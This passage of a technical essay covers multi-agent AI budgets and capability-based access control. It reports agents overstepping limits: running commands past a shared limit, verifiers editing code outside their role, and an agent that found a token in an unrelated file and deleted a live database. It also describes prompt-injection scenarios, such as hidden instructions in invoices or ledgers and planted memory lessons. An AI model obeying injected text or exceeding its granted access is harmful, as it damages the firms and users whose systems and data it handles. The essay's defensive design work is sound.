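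Each term is an accuracy. The left bracket is the gain from coordination, and the right bracket is the gain from extra spending. Ideally, the "independent attempts" term is the best accuracy agents could reach with the same resources but without reading each other's work. In practice, researchers often use a majority vote among several answers instead.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this to earlier results from 14 pairings of models and tests. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote among five agents before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, and the same agents were right 71.5% of the time after debating. The extra attempts added almost 8 points, and the debate then lost about 3 of them, even though it used more compute. Comparing only the single attempt with the result after debate would make debate appear to add 4.5 points. Across the studies in *PACE*, 123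 team results beat a single attempt, but 53 of those did no better than repeated independent attempts.

A message can pass on only part of what its sender has read, as Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, so an ideal agent with all the original material could do at least as well as one that had only the messages. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, giving single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. The single agent came first, or was statistically tied for first, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. But real models lose track of long or cluttered material, so a team that filters it well could overtake a single agent.

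Teams do best when a job splits into parts that agents can work on at the same time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same limit on total steps. On financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings, teams with a central coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for single agents. On a planning test based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, teams scored 39–70% lower than single agents in relative terms. Across all the tests, teams scored 0.3% lower on average.

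The comparison held steps equal, but not tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that a centrally coordinated team needed almost four times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, so the extra tokens may explain part of the gain in finance.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation configurations, all on software and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule, not a universal one.

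The 45% rule did not carry over to customer service. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single agent with a team of three in about 7,950 simulated conversations. The team shared one token budget among three agents: a planner that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy adviser. The team scored 28 points lower on average. In the two settings where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

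The team of agents that Yang and Shi tested had a serious handicap, though. The planner never saw the tools' technical descriptions, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the changes it was told to make exactly as written. Their result is good evidence that a shared budget won't make up for bad coordination, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

### Strategies that span several tasks

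Agents that all have the same material can't give each other new information, only further reasoning about that material. The case for sharing data is therefore strongest when each task holds a different piece of the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of them are true. An agent needs all three facts to work out the answer, because knowing only one or two leaves it no better than guessing.

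An agent that can read several of a firm's accounts can spot patterns that don't show up in any one of them. Suppose a supplier splits one large purchase into three invoices, each just below the amount that needs a manager's approval, and sends them to three departments. An agent confined to one department's account sees an ordinary invoice, but an agent that can read all three accounts can add them up and see that the total is over the limit. It doesn't need permission to pay from any of the accounts, so the firm could share read access and keep payment access separate, though a compromised agent could then leak the records of all three departments.

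Agents may also fail to use the evidence they receive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a four-option multiple-choice problem among several agents and had them debate. The debating agents did better than a set of independent attempts that used less compute, but worse than agents given mismatched messages as a placebo and worse than random guessing.

Agents can also reuse what earlier tasks revealed, such as the supplier's odd billing format. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a simple version, using one model's record of successes and failures to help set another model's budget. The two models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.86. With a fixed ranking based on the first model's record, the second model solved 167 of the 500 tasks, slightly more than the 162 it solved with the method that kept adjusting as it went.

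On a different set of tasks, an allocator that started with results from elsewhere solved 46 tasks, while one that started with no information solved about 52, probably because the two settings were too different. Agents that share a memory therefore need to check where each lesson came from and whether it fits the current task. They can also pick up false lessons that an attacker has planted in the memory.

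Research teams can share a budget by moving it towards the most promising ideas as they learn more. *EULER* (2026) describes a system that works on mathematical problems by looking for useful links to other areas of mathematics. Its developers compared several ways of dividing the same total budget among these links. When they moved money after every round of tests, the system solved two more problems than when they fixed the division after the first round. Most of the change came after the second round, when money from failed ideas went to nine promising links with distant fields. Eleven links to neighbouring fields had produced nothing new and received no more money.

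In the same study, a team of different models solved 12.8 problems on average, compared with 11.1 for a team built on one model and 10.2 for the best single model. All three cost almost the same, so the difference didn't come from extra spending. The numbers of problems are small, but both comparisons show a gain from sharing at a fixed cost. If each idea had had a separate budget, money left over from failed ideas would have gone unused.

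## Keeping a shared budget within its limit

A pool saves money only if the agents' total spending stays within it. A team can overspend even when every agent keeps to its own limit, so the system needs a way to control the total.

### Two spends of 6 from a budget of 10

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) states that if two or more agents share a budget B and each checks only its own spending, two of them can start from the same state and each make a valid spend, but together exceed B. For example, with a budget of 10 and nothing spent, two agents can each spend 6, for a total of 12. Neither agent made an error, because neither could see what the other was spending.

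Even if both agents can see the balance, they can still overspend, because both can read "10 left" before either spends. The check and the spend have to happen as a single step, with no other spend in between.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced the fault with three agents running at the same time on a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent. Each agent made one model call costing 23 units. The agents checked the balance before calling and recorded the cost afterwards, so all three saw the full balance and went ahead, spending 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials. The trials were almost identical by design, so they show that the fault is repeatable, but not how often it happens in real systems.

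Overspending does happen in real systems. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. Of the 110 reports in a wider catalogue, which also includes requests for missing budget controls, 11 concern costs that multiplied when one agent delegated work to several others. Khan searched specifically for such reports, so the catalogue can't show how common they are.

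### A ledger or fixed quotas

One of the two repairs Heng describes is a ledger, a single record of total spending. The software that keeps the ledger checks every spend and refuses any that would take the total over the limit. It must track the exact balance, not just whether any money is left, because a request for 5 is fine with 10 left but too much with 1 left.

The other fix is to divide the budget into fixed quotas that add up to B. Each agent then needs to track only its own spending, and the total cannot exceed B even if the agents never communicate. But one agent can't borrow another's unused share. With quotas of 5 and 5, an agent that needs 6 has to stop at 5, even if the other agent spends nothing.

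Both repairs have to account for the fact that a model call's exact cost is unknown until the call ends. A ledger can reserve a maximum amount before the call and return the unspent part afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a software layer for running agents, distinguishes this reservation from a simple check, which holds no money and so lets other agents spend the balance. If a call breaks off and its cost can't be determined, the system charges the whole reservation.

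Khan tested both repairs with the same three agents. The program estimated that each call would cost 31 units, although the true cost was 23.

| Method | Total budget | Calls allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance, record the cost later | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Reserve 31 units per call in a ledger | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Fixed quotas of 20 units | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed quotas of 33 units | 100 | 3 | 69 |

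The budget of 60 units could have covered two calls, which would have used 46 units in total. The ledger allowed only one because each call had to reserve 31 units, and two reservations come to 62. If the other agents had waited for the first call to end, its refund would have raised the balance to 37, enough for a second call. With a quota of 20 units per agent, no agent could reserve 31, so the whole budget went unused.

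More accurate estimates reserve less of the budget unnecessarily. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Getting an exact token count before each call cut the excess to 10% or less, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Estimates are least reliable for reasoning models, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

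Many developers use limits that do neither of these things. Khan tested five common setups with a limit of $0.02, giving an agent a task that made it keep retrying. Three setups limited the number of steps or turns, and two tracked spending but acted only after a call had been paid for. All five overspent in every one of 30 runs. A step limit would have ended the $47,000 loop much sooner, but the amount spent before it takes effect depends on the price of each step.

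### Twenty command runs on TeamBench

Heng also tested the repairs on a team of agents doing a longer task from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark divides work among a planner that reads the requirements, an executor that does the work and a verifier that checks it. Each agent works in its own container, which holds only what its role requires. In Heng's experiment, the agents shared a limit of 20 commands. They all used GPT-6 Sol, and the team attempted the task five times under each condition.

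Ordinary teams exceeded the 20-command limit in all five runs, using between 57 and 72 commands. When the agents could see the live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but they still went over in four of five runs. When the surrounding software kept the count and enforced the limit, every run used exactly 20 commands, and the software blocked between 1 and 32 further attempts per run. Enforcement did not appear to harm the work, as the average score for partial progress was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary teams.

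Heng presents this as a test of the proposition, but it also seems to show that the agents failed to obey the limit, not just that they lacked information. If three agents read the count at the same moment, they might run one or two commands too many, but that could hardly produce a median of 29. The agents probably carried on after they could see that the limit had passed. A ledger prevents both problems.

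Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also kept all five runs within the limit. The quota teams' partial-progress score of 0.960 isn't comparable with the ledger teams' 0.874, because the ledger teams also had to satisfy a sign-off check that Heng had turned off for the quota teams. A third method, which blocked any command that would leave fewer than five remaining, prevented overspending but left part of the budget unused.

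The experiment covers one budgeted task and one model. Its five runs are enough to show that a working refusal mechanism stops the 21st command, since that follows from how the software works, but too few to show that refusing commands never harms the result.

An earlier attempt by Heng failed because a ledger can limit only the quantity it counts. The software capped an internal count that the task already kept under control, while the teams were overspending on shell commands, running between 22 and 67 of them. Teams with and without the safeguard each passed one run in nine.

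Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between instructions and enforcement when they tested the roles. Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when they had only written instructions to stay in their role, and 72 times when the software enforced the roles. The share of tasks passed was about the same, so someone checking only the pass rates would have missed the difference.

### Budgets that agents delegate

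An agent with a budget may hand part of its job to other agents, which may delegate in turn. Ye and Tan designed Agent Contracts for this situation. Each contract specifies the agent's inputs, outputs, tools, resource limits, time limit, tests for success and conditions for stopping. A conservation rule prevents the budgets an agent hands out, at any level, from adding up to more than its own.

The delegating agent first holds back a reserve R, typically 10–15% of its budget B, for coordination and unexpected costs. If it doesn't know which jobs will be hard, it gives each of n agents an equal share, (B − R)/n. If it does, it can give larger shares to the harder jobs. *ZEBRA* also sets its shares before any agent starts, so a poor estimate affects the whole run.

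Agent Contracts can correct for this as the work proceeds. When an agent finishes, whatever it didn't spend returns to the pool. If agent j received b_j and spent c_j, the money available to the agents still working is

R + the sum of (b_j − c_j) over all finished agents.

Each agent therefore has a protected share while it works, and its savings can later pay for a harder job.

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, each with a different point of comparison.

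| Experiment | Limits tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 coding problems, with a writer and a reviewer | 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds, with budget updates | No token limit and 6 rounds | 3,461 tokens on average instead of 34,606; 52.9% solved instead of 60.0% |
| 50 research topics, with three agents in sequence | A share for each agent and limits on tool use | No limits | Delegated shares never exceeded the total; quality varied less |
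| 50 logic puzzles | Time limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, with more reasoning at each level | Each other | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| 24 crisis-communication tasks | A quality target and a limit on rounds | Neither | 23% fewer tokens, with similar quality |

The paper's headline figure, a 90% reduction in tokens, comes from the coding experiment. The token cap itself can have contributed little, because the average run with limits used only about 7% of the 50,000 tokens it was allowed. The savings must have come mainly from the tighter limit on rounds and from the budget messages, which may have made the agents briefer. Ye and Tan changed all three together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A few very large runs also raised the average for the unlimited agents, whose token use had a standard deviation of about 73,000, twice the mean.

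The agents with limits solved 37 of the 70 problems, compared with 42 for those without. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. A firm that values a solved problem far more than the tokens saved might prefer agents without limits.

In the research experiment, one agent used 56,000 tokens from a share of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The software checks token use only between actions, so a single large call can exceed a share. The shares still added up to no more than the total, so Ye and Tan could report no violations of the conservation rule. The variance in quality was 26.7 times lower with limits, but only 1.4 times lower after excluding one disastrous run without them.

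None of the experiments compared fixed shares with shares that return to the pool. The second design looks sensible, but there is no measurement of how much extra work the returned money pays for.

### Agents' forecasts of their own spending

A pool would be easier to manage if agents could predict how much more they needed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *BAGEN* with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each model working without a budget, then replayed the run and paused after every step. At each pause, the model had to give a range for how much more it would need or declare that it could not finish.

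The models forecast costs badly. Their predicted ranges contained the true cost at most 50% of the time (Gemini on the warehouse task) and, in the worst case, never. In all 20 pairings of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that went on to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. How well a model did a task was only weakly related to how well it forecast the task's cost.

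The forecasts still had some value. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But Lin and colleagues counted tokens saved without subtracting those used to make the forecasts, so their result doesn't show that a firm would complete more tasks by stopping runs early. It is therefore compatible with the finding by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who counted the tasks solved with a fixed budget and found that stopping attempts early did not help.

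Training on the puzzles raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%, but its predicted ranges contained the amount it actually used only 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Other small models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their score when tested on another, so a firm might have to train its agents separately for invoices, refunds and software tests.

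Training can also teach agents to stay within a budget without having to forecast how much of it they will use. Lamb and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding agents during training. Before training, their larger model solved 37% of tasks within a limit of 36 steps, and their smaller one solved 19%. Agents rewarded only for success still tended to exceed the budget after training.

The simple method of rewarding agents only when they succeeded within the budget worked well. Across the tests, it came within an average of 3.3 percentage points of the best method at each budget. A fixed penalty for any overspending generally helped the agents keep to the limit, but they completed fewer tasks, with an average gap of 6 points. Agents trained on budgets also used their steps more efficiently. With a limit of 10 steps, they made about 1.9 calls to other services per step, while agents trained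 only to succeed made about one.

No training method kept every run within budget. Trained agents should reach the limit less often and have done more useful work when they do, but the software still has to enforce the limit.

### A capped pool for the 25 tasks

The firm with 25 tasks a day can combine a ledger with protected shares. Its tasks cost $40 on average, with a standard deviation of $20, and it has a pool of $1,200. Dividing the pool into fixed quotas would give each task $48. If costs follow a bell curve, about a third of the tasks would need more than that. An open pool would let those tasks finish, but it would also let one runaway task spend everything.

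In a capped pool, the firm could hold back $150, or 12.5%, and divide the rest into protected shares of $42. A task that needs more than $42 can draw on the reserve and on money returned by finished tasks, up to a cap of $120. Before each call, the ledger adds the call's reservation to the task's spending and checks two conditions:

- The task has spent no more than $120.
- The spending of all finished tasks, plus the larger of $42 and actual spending for each unfinished task, is no more than $1,200.

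The second condition protects the $42 share of every task that hasn't finished. *Agent libOS* uses a similar arrangement. It charges each operation to the agent that performs it and to every agent above it in the chain of delegation, so a single operation has to fit within several limits at once.

| Arrangement | Total budget | Most that one runaway task can spend | Protected for each other task |
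|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | $2,000 | $80 | $80 |
| Fixed quotas | $1,200 | $48 | $48 |
| Open pool | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 |
| Capped pool | $1,200 | $120 | $42 |

If one runaway task reaches the cap, the other 24 have $1,080 between them and need $960 on average. If their costs are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about an 11% chance that they will need more than $1,080. Even then, each can spend its first $42.

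The order in which tasks finish also matters. On an average day, the tasks that cost more than $42 need about $175 on top of their shares, which is more than the $150 reserve. The cheaper tasks leave about $225 unspent, but the ledger can't release this money until those tasks finish. If all 25 tasks start together, some of the expensive ones may have to wait. The firm can reduce the delay by starting the tasks it expects to be cheap before the others.

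The cap will sometimes stop a task that is hard but worth finishing. A software test that needs $200 would halt at $120, perhaps with nothing usable. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that simple usage limits often waste tokens in this way. The firm could have the agent save its work and request more money before it reaches the cap. Whoever decides should expect the agent's estimate to be too low. If the other tasks have cost the average amount, the pool can cover the full $200, so the firm can raise the cap.

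The ledger also has to count everything that draws on the budget. If it tracks model tokens but leaves out the fees for web searches or rented machines, the firm will repeat the mistake in Heng's first experiment. Even a perfect ledger can't stop an agent with one dollar left from deleting a database if the agent's credentials allow it.

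## Credentials that carry only the access a task needs

An ordinary program can usually do anything that the account running it can do, so a word processor could delete its user's photographs. Under capability-based security, a program starts with no access. It must receive a capability token for each resource and present that token every time it uses the resource. Computer scientists worked out most of the idea between 1966 and 1975, and several recent designs for limiting agents' access draw on it.

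### Permission by name and permission by token

The usual way to protect a file is an access control list, which records the accounts that may use the file and what each may do with it. When a program asks to open the file, the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the rights of the account the program is running under. The program doesn't choose which of those rights to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished* and compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people.

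Dennis and Van Horn (1966), in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, proposed giving each running job a list of tokens. Each token pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the job could read it, write to it or run it as a program. The job referred to objects by their position on the list, so it couldn't reach anything that wasn't there. They were designing for computers that shared memory and processing power among many users, and they wanted to keep one user's job from interfering with another's.

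Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define such a token as an "unforgeable ticket". Their section on *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* describes one way to prevent forgery, which is to add a bit to every word of memory that marks whether the word is a token. Only a special instruction can switch the bit on, and any ordinary write switches it off. A program can therefore copy a token it holds but can't make one up.

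Tokens on the internet are usually strings of characters that anyone who sees them can copy. The thief in the Drift case needed only copies. Miller and colleagues distinguish these copyable keys, which can leave in any outgoing message, from tokens that the operating system controls. A program can pass a controlled token only to a program it is already connected to, so an administrator can isolate a group of programs by giving them no connection to the rest.

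Tokens also make it easier to give each task its own rights. An access control list needs stable names, so in practice it gives rights to accounts. Every program running under an account then shares that account's rights. In a capability system, each running copy of a program has its own tokens. The firm with 25 tasks a day could run the same agent 25 times and give each run different access.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

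*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who used the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file called STAT in the same directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

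One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to BILL, the file that held the billing records. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

Every obvious fix had a flaw. If the compiler rejected all requests to put output in SYSX, people with a legitimate reason to put it there couldn't. If it rejected only BILL, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own permission and its user's, but some programs needed more than two sources of permission. When Hardy last wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

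Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both Tymshare and the customer and could not keep their permissions apart. With capability tokens, Tymshare would give the compiler a token only for STAT, and each customer would supply a token for their own output file. A customer without a token for BILL could not send output there, because the token both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it.

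The compiler would still have to use each token for its proper purpose. Miller and colleagues point out that a program can still become a confused deputy if it tries every token it holds until one works.

### Narrowing access and taking it back

A program under test is likely to contain faults, so Dennis and Van Horn let a programmer's main job start a second job with its own list of tokens. The main job could copy its tokens to the new list and reduce their rights, for example by letting the second job run a block of memory but not read it. The main job could never grant more rights than it had, and it could later erase tokens from the second list.

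Erasing a token is harder when the recipient can store copies elsewhere. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, Doe gives Smith a token to read a file, then remembers that the file contains something confidential. By then Smith may have stored copies of the token in unknown places and given some to other people. Doe could destroy the file, but that would also cut off everyone who should still have it. With an access control list, Doe can instead remove Smith's name, because the computer checks the list at every use.

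Redell, in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974), examined this conflict between passing access on freely and withdrawing it later, and proposed pointing the token at an intermediary. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She gives him a token for an intermediary that forwards his requests to the file until she turns it off. Bob can pass his token to Ted, but Ted's requests go through the same intermediary, so Alice can cut off both of them together. If she sets up a separate intermediary for each person she shares with, she can cut off Bob without affecting the others.

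The intermediary can't take back what Bob has already read. It also does little to help find out who has copies of the token, whereas an access control list names everyone who may use the file.

### A subtask for a second agent

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues adapted these ideas for internet services in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

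The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key K. It picks a random identifier n and computes a signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

The first token consists of n and s₀. To add a restriction c₁, the holder uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder then passes on n, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The next holder can add a restriction c₂ by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and passing on s₂ instead of s₁.

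When someone presents the token, the service starts from K, recomputes the chain and checks that it ends in the same signature. To delete c₂, a holder would need s₁, which was never passed on. Adding a looser restriction doesn't widen access either, because the service enforces every restriction. If one restriction allows records 100 to 500 and another allows records 1 to 1,000, the token works only for records 100 to 500.

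Suppose the firm's accounts system accepts macaroons, and an agent paying a supplier's invoices asks a second agent to check whether invoice 117 matches the order.

| Holder | Restrictions on the token | Resulting access |
|---|---|---|
| The software that starts tasks | None | The whole accounts system |
| Invoice agent | Supplier 12 only; read or pay; at most $5,000 per payment; until 5 p.m. | One supplier's invoices and payments for the day |
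| Checking agent | All of the invoice agent's restrictions, plus: invoice 117 only; read only; until 10.15 a.m. | One invoice for a few minutes |

The software running the invoice agent can make the checking agent's token without contacting the accounts system. If hidden text in the invoice leads the checking agent to attempt a payment, the accounts system rejects it because the token is read-only. If the text leads the agent to send its token to an attacker, the attacker can read one invoice until 10.15. The token could also be restricted to work only from the firm's own network address.

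The firm can also require fresh proof from another service that the task is still active, a requirement Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat. When the firm cancels the task, that service stops issuing proofs, and every token derived from the original stops working once the last proof expires. This gives the firm much of the control that Alice gets from an intermediary, without routing every request through one. But if the proof service breaks down, all the tasks that depend on it stop.

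Macaroons do not divide a budget. The $5,000 limit applies to each payment, so the accounts system would still need a ledger to limit the total.

The checking agent can also repeat the hidden text in its reply to the invoice agent, which does have the right to pay.

### Agents that choose which token to use

Once Tymshare's programmers had tied each token to a purpose, no file name a customer typed could have changed the compiler's choice. But an AI agent decides as it works which tool to use and for what purpose, and the text it reads can influence that decision. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore treat prompt injection as a version of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text leads the agent to misuse the user's authority.

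Giving the agent capability tokens doesn't fully solve this. At Tymshare, a customer who wanted output in BILL would have had to supply a token for that file. An attacker who writes to an agent supplies only text, such as "attach the customer list", and the agent may carry out the instruction with a token it already holds. The instruction and the authority then come from different people, as they did when the compiler overwrote the billing records.

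Secure systems normally rely on a small part that enforces a rule the same way every time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model can't fill that role. In their example, a model correctly denies improper access 99% of the time, and an attacker can exploit the 1% of the time it fails.

A model that can read its own access token can be manipulated into revealing it. Current designs therefore store tokens and control their use in the conventional software around the model (the harness).

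### Checks between the agent and its tools

CaMeL and Progent are two research systems that restrict an agent's tool calls. With CaMeL, the agent first writes a short program to complete the user's task. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that conventional software can then trace the program's steps and where its data goes. A document that the program reads later can supply data, such as an address, but it can't add a step. The software still has to check where that data may be used, since the address could belong to an attacker.

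Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A rule could allow emails to the firm's own addresses and block all others, whatever the agent had read.

Both approaches need tools with clear meanings, such as "send email" or "read invoice". But some agents operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks does little to distinguish reading a page from deleting an account. For these agents, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which applies rules to the requests the browser sends to websites.

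*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal for Cloudflare, covers an agent's access for the whole of a task. A person or an authorised system defines a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the software compares the template with the rights of the user and the agent service, and with the data owner's rules. The task receives a credential that grants only the access all of them allow, and the agent can't negotiate for more. The credential expires when the task ends.

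The credential works only with a second key, which the harness holds without exposing it to the model, so a stolen copy is useless by itself. DPoP, an existing standard for such credentials, confirms who is making a request and where it is going, but not its contents. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request, check it, and send it unchanged.

Network controls provide a second layer of protection by blocking connections that bypass the harness. If a bug in the harness lets a bad request through, the network controls may still stop it. But the harness and the network controls depend on the same record of what the task is allowed to do, so both must block everything if that record becomes unavailable.

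The most unusual part of the model is the Trust Ratchet, which removes access when an agent receives sensitive data. In Silverlock's example, an agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two of the firm's ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. At first the agent can also open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the harness removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk before letting the agent read the report.

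One of the ledgers contains a hidden instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it, but the harness blocks the attachment. The agent can still post its summary, which has a fixed format with numbers and a status but no free text. A fixed format would also help the firm's invoice agent. If the checking agent could reply only "match" or "no match", it could not pass on hidden instructions, although it could still give the wrong answer.

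This is a worked example, not a test, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network services the model requires. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker had taken over, or by a route the controls don't cover. The ratchet would also block an agent that had a good reason to open a support case after reading the report.

### Access for a few minutes

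Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions recommends just-in-time elevation. The agent keeps one identity with very limited access, which makes it easier to monitor and shut down. When a task needs more access, the agent receives a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, then automatically returns to its normal access. An agent that investigates faults could read logs all day but be allowed to restart a server only while making a repair.

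The automatic return matters because people forget to remove access by hand. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read role, later asks it to fix what it finds, and adds write permissions without reconsidering the original role. Temporary access with no expiry "becomes permanent access in practice".

A time limit works best against theft. If a token is valid for ten minutes a day, a stolen copy is useless for more than 99% of the day. A time limit does much less to prevent an agent's own mistakes, because the agent makes them while the token is valid. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token with the same rights would have allowed the same deletion. A firm therefore needs to limit what a token can do as well as how long it lasts.

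### Tasks that turn out to need more

All these designs require someone to know in advance what a task needs, but an agent often finds out only after it starts. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent that a user asks to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent may discover that the issue depends on another one, which a good summary should also cover.

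The harness could let the agent ask for more access, but by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. A request to open a related issue looks much the same whether the agent had a sensible idea or followed a planted instruction. Restarting the agent with an empty context avoids the problem, but the agent loses what it has learned.

Silverlock's approach is safer because a running task can never gain access beyond its original limit, even with a person's approval. If it needs more, someone must authorise a new task in a fresh environment, and any sensitive data the new task receives keeps its restrictions. A person can approve a risky action during the task only if the template already allowed for it. Microsoft's temporary elevation is more flexible, but its safety depends on whoever grants the access noticing when an attacker has prompted the request.

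The firm could combine the two by listing likely extra needs in advance. The template for a software test might include the right to read related projects, which the harness would activate only when the test refers to one. Rights to change live systems would still require a new task. This approach covers common needs but not rare ones, and an attacker may be able to activate any extra right in the template.

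A firm can use records of past tasks to improve the template. If an agent never uses a permission, the firm may be able to remove it, and if tasks keep failing for lack of one, the firm may need to add it. Silverlock calls for a person to make these decisions because both kinds of evidence can mislead. An unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can make a forbidden request look routine by repeating it. Any change applies only to later tasks.

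### Services that accept only broad keys

Macaroons work only if the service that receives them can check their restrictions, but many services offer only a few broad kinds of key. Railway, for example, could limit a token to one project but apparently couldn't limit it to changing web domains.

A firm can put its own gateway in front of such a service. The gateway keeps the broad key, accepts narrow tokens from agents and forwards only the requests those tokens allow. It is a version of Redell's intermediary, and the firm can use it to withdraw an agent's access even if the service cannot. PocketOS could have given its agent a gateway that forwarded requests to add or remove domains and rejected requests to delete volumes.

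Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons partly to avoid such gateways, which add delay and require everyone involved to trust them. A gateway must also understand each request well enough to tell a harmless change from a destructive one, so the firm has to update it when the service changes. It also holds broad keys in one place, so an attacker who broke into it would get the keys to many systems at once, as the Drift attacker did.

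The gateway also fails if the agent can reach another copy of the broad key. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file, and could have done so even with a gateway in place. The firm would have to find and replace old keys before relying on the gateway.

Hardy thought that adding capability tokens to older forms of protection sometimes brought more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages, and that tokens had to be the foundation. His company, Key Logic, had an operating system built on them. But few firms can rebuild the services they depend on, so for most the realistic alternative to a gateway is to give the agent the broad key.

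### Narrow tokens that add up to broad access

An agent's access tokens may each look harmless but be dangerous in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. Someone may have had a good reason to approve each connection, but nobody approved what the agent can do by combining them. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, though neither permission alone allows this.

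Checking combinations of tokens takes much more work than checking each token separately. An agent with ten tokens has 45 possible pairs, and some harmful combinations involve three or more tokens. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and named limiting combined access as one of the main unsolved problems.

The Trust Ratchet addresses part of this problem by removing outgoing routes once the agent has read sensitive data, so it needs accurate labels for that data. It also applies to one task at a time, so two tasks could still combine their information through a shared file or memory that the labels don't cover.

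Combined access is even harder to control when one agent serves several people. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same agent in a group chat, but only Alice is allowed to see the firm's revenue figures. The agent uses the figures to summarise a discussion for Alice. If Bob then asks about the discussion and the agent draws on that summary, it may reveal the figures to him. To prevent this, the software would have to track who is allowed to see each piece of information, even after the model has combined several pieces into one answer.

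Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does this from start to finish. The firm can give Alice and Bob separate agents, which then can't learn from each other's work. Or it can let them share an agent limited to information both may see, but then Alice can't ask it about revenue.

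## Separating where agents run and what they remember

Giving Alice and Bob separate agents protects the revenue figures only if the agents also run in separate places and keep separate notes. Two agents with different tokens may still read each other's files on a shared machine, and if they share notes, a note one saves today can change what the other does next week.

### Three places to run an agent

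Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Willison praises Anthropic's account of its own products as an exception. Anthropic uses a different design for each of three products.

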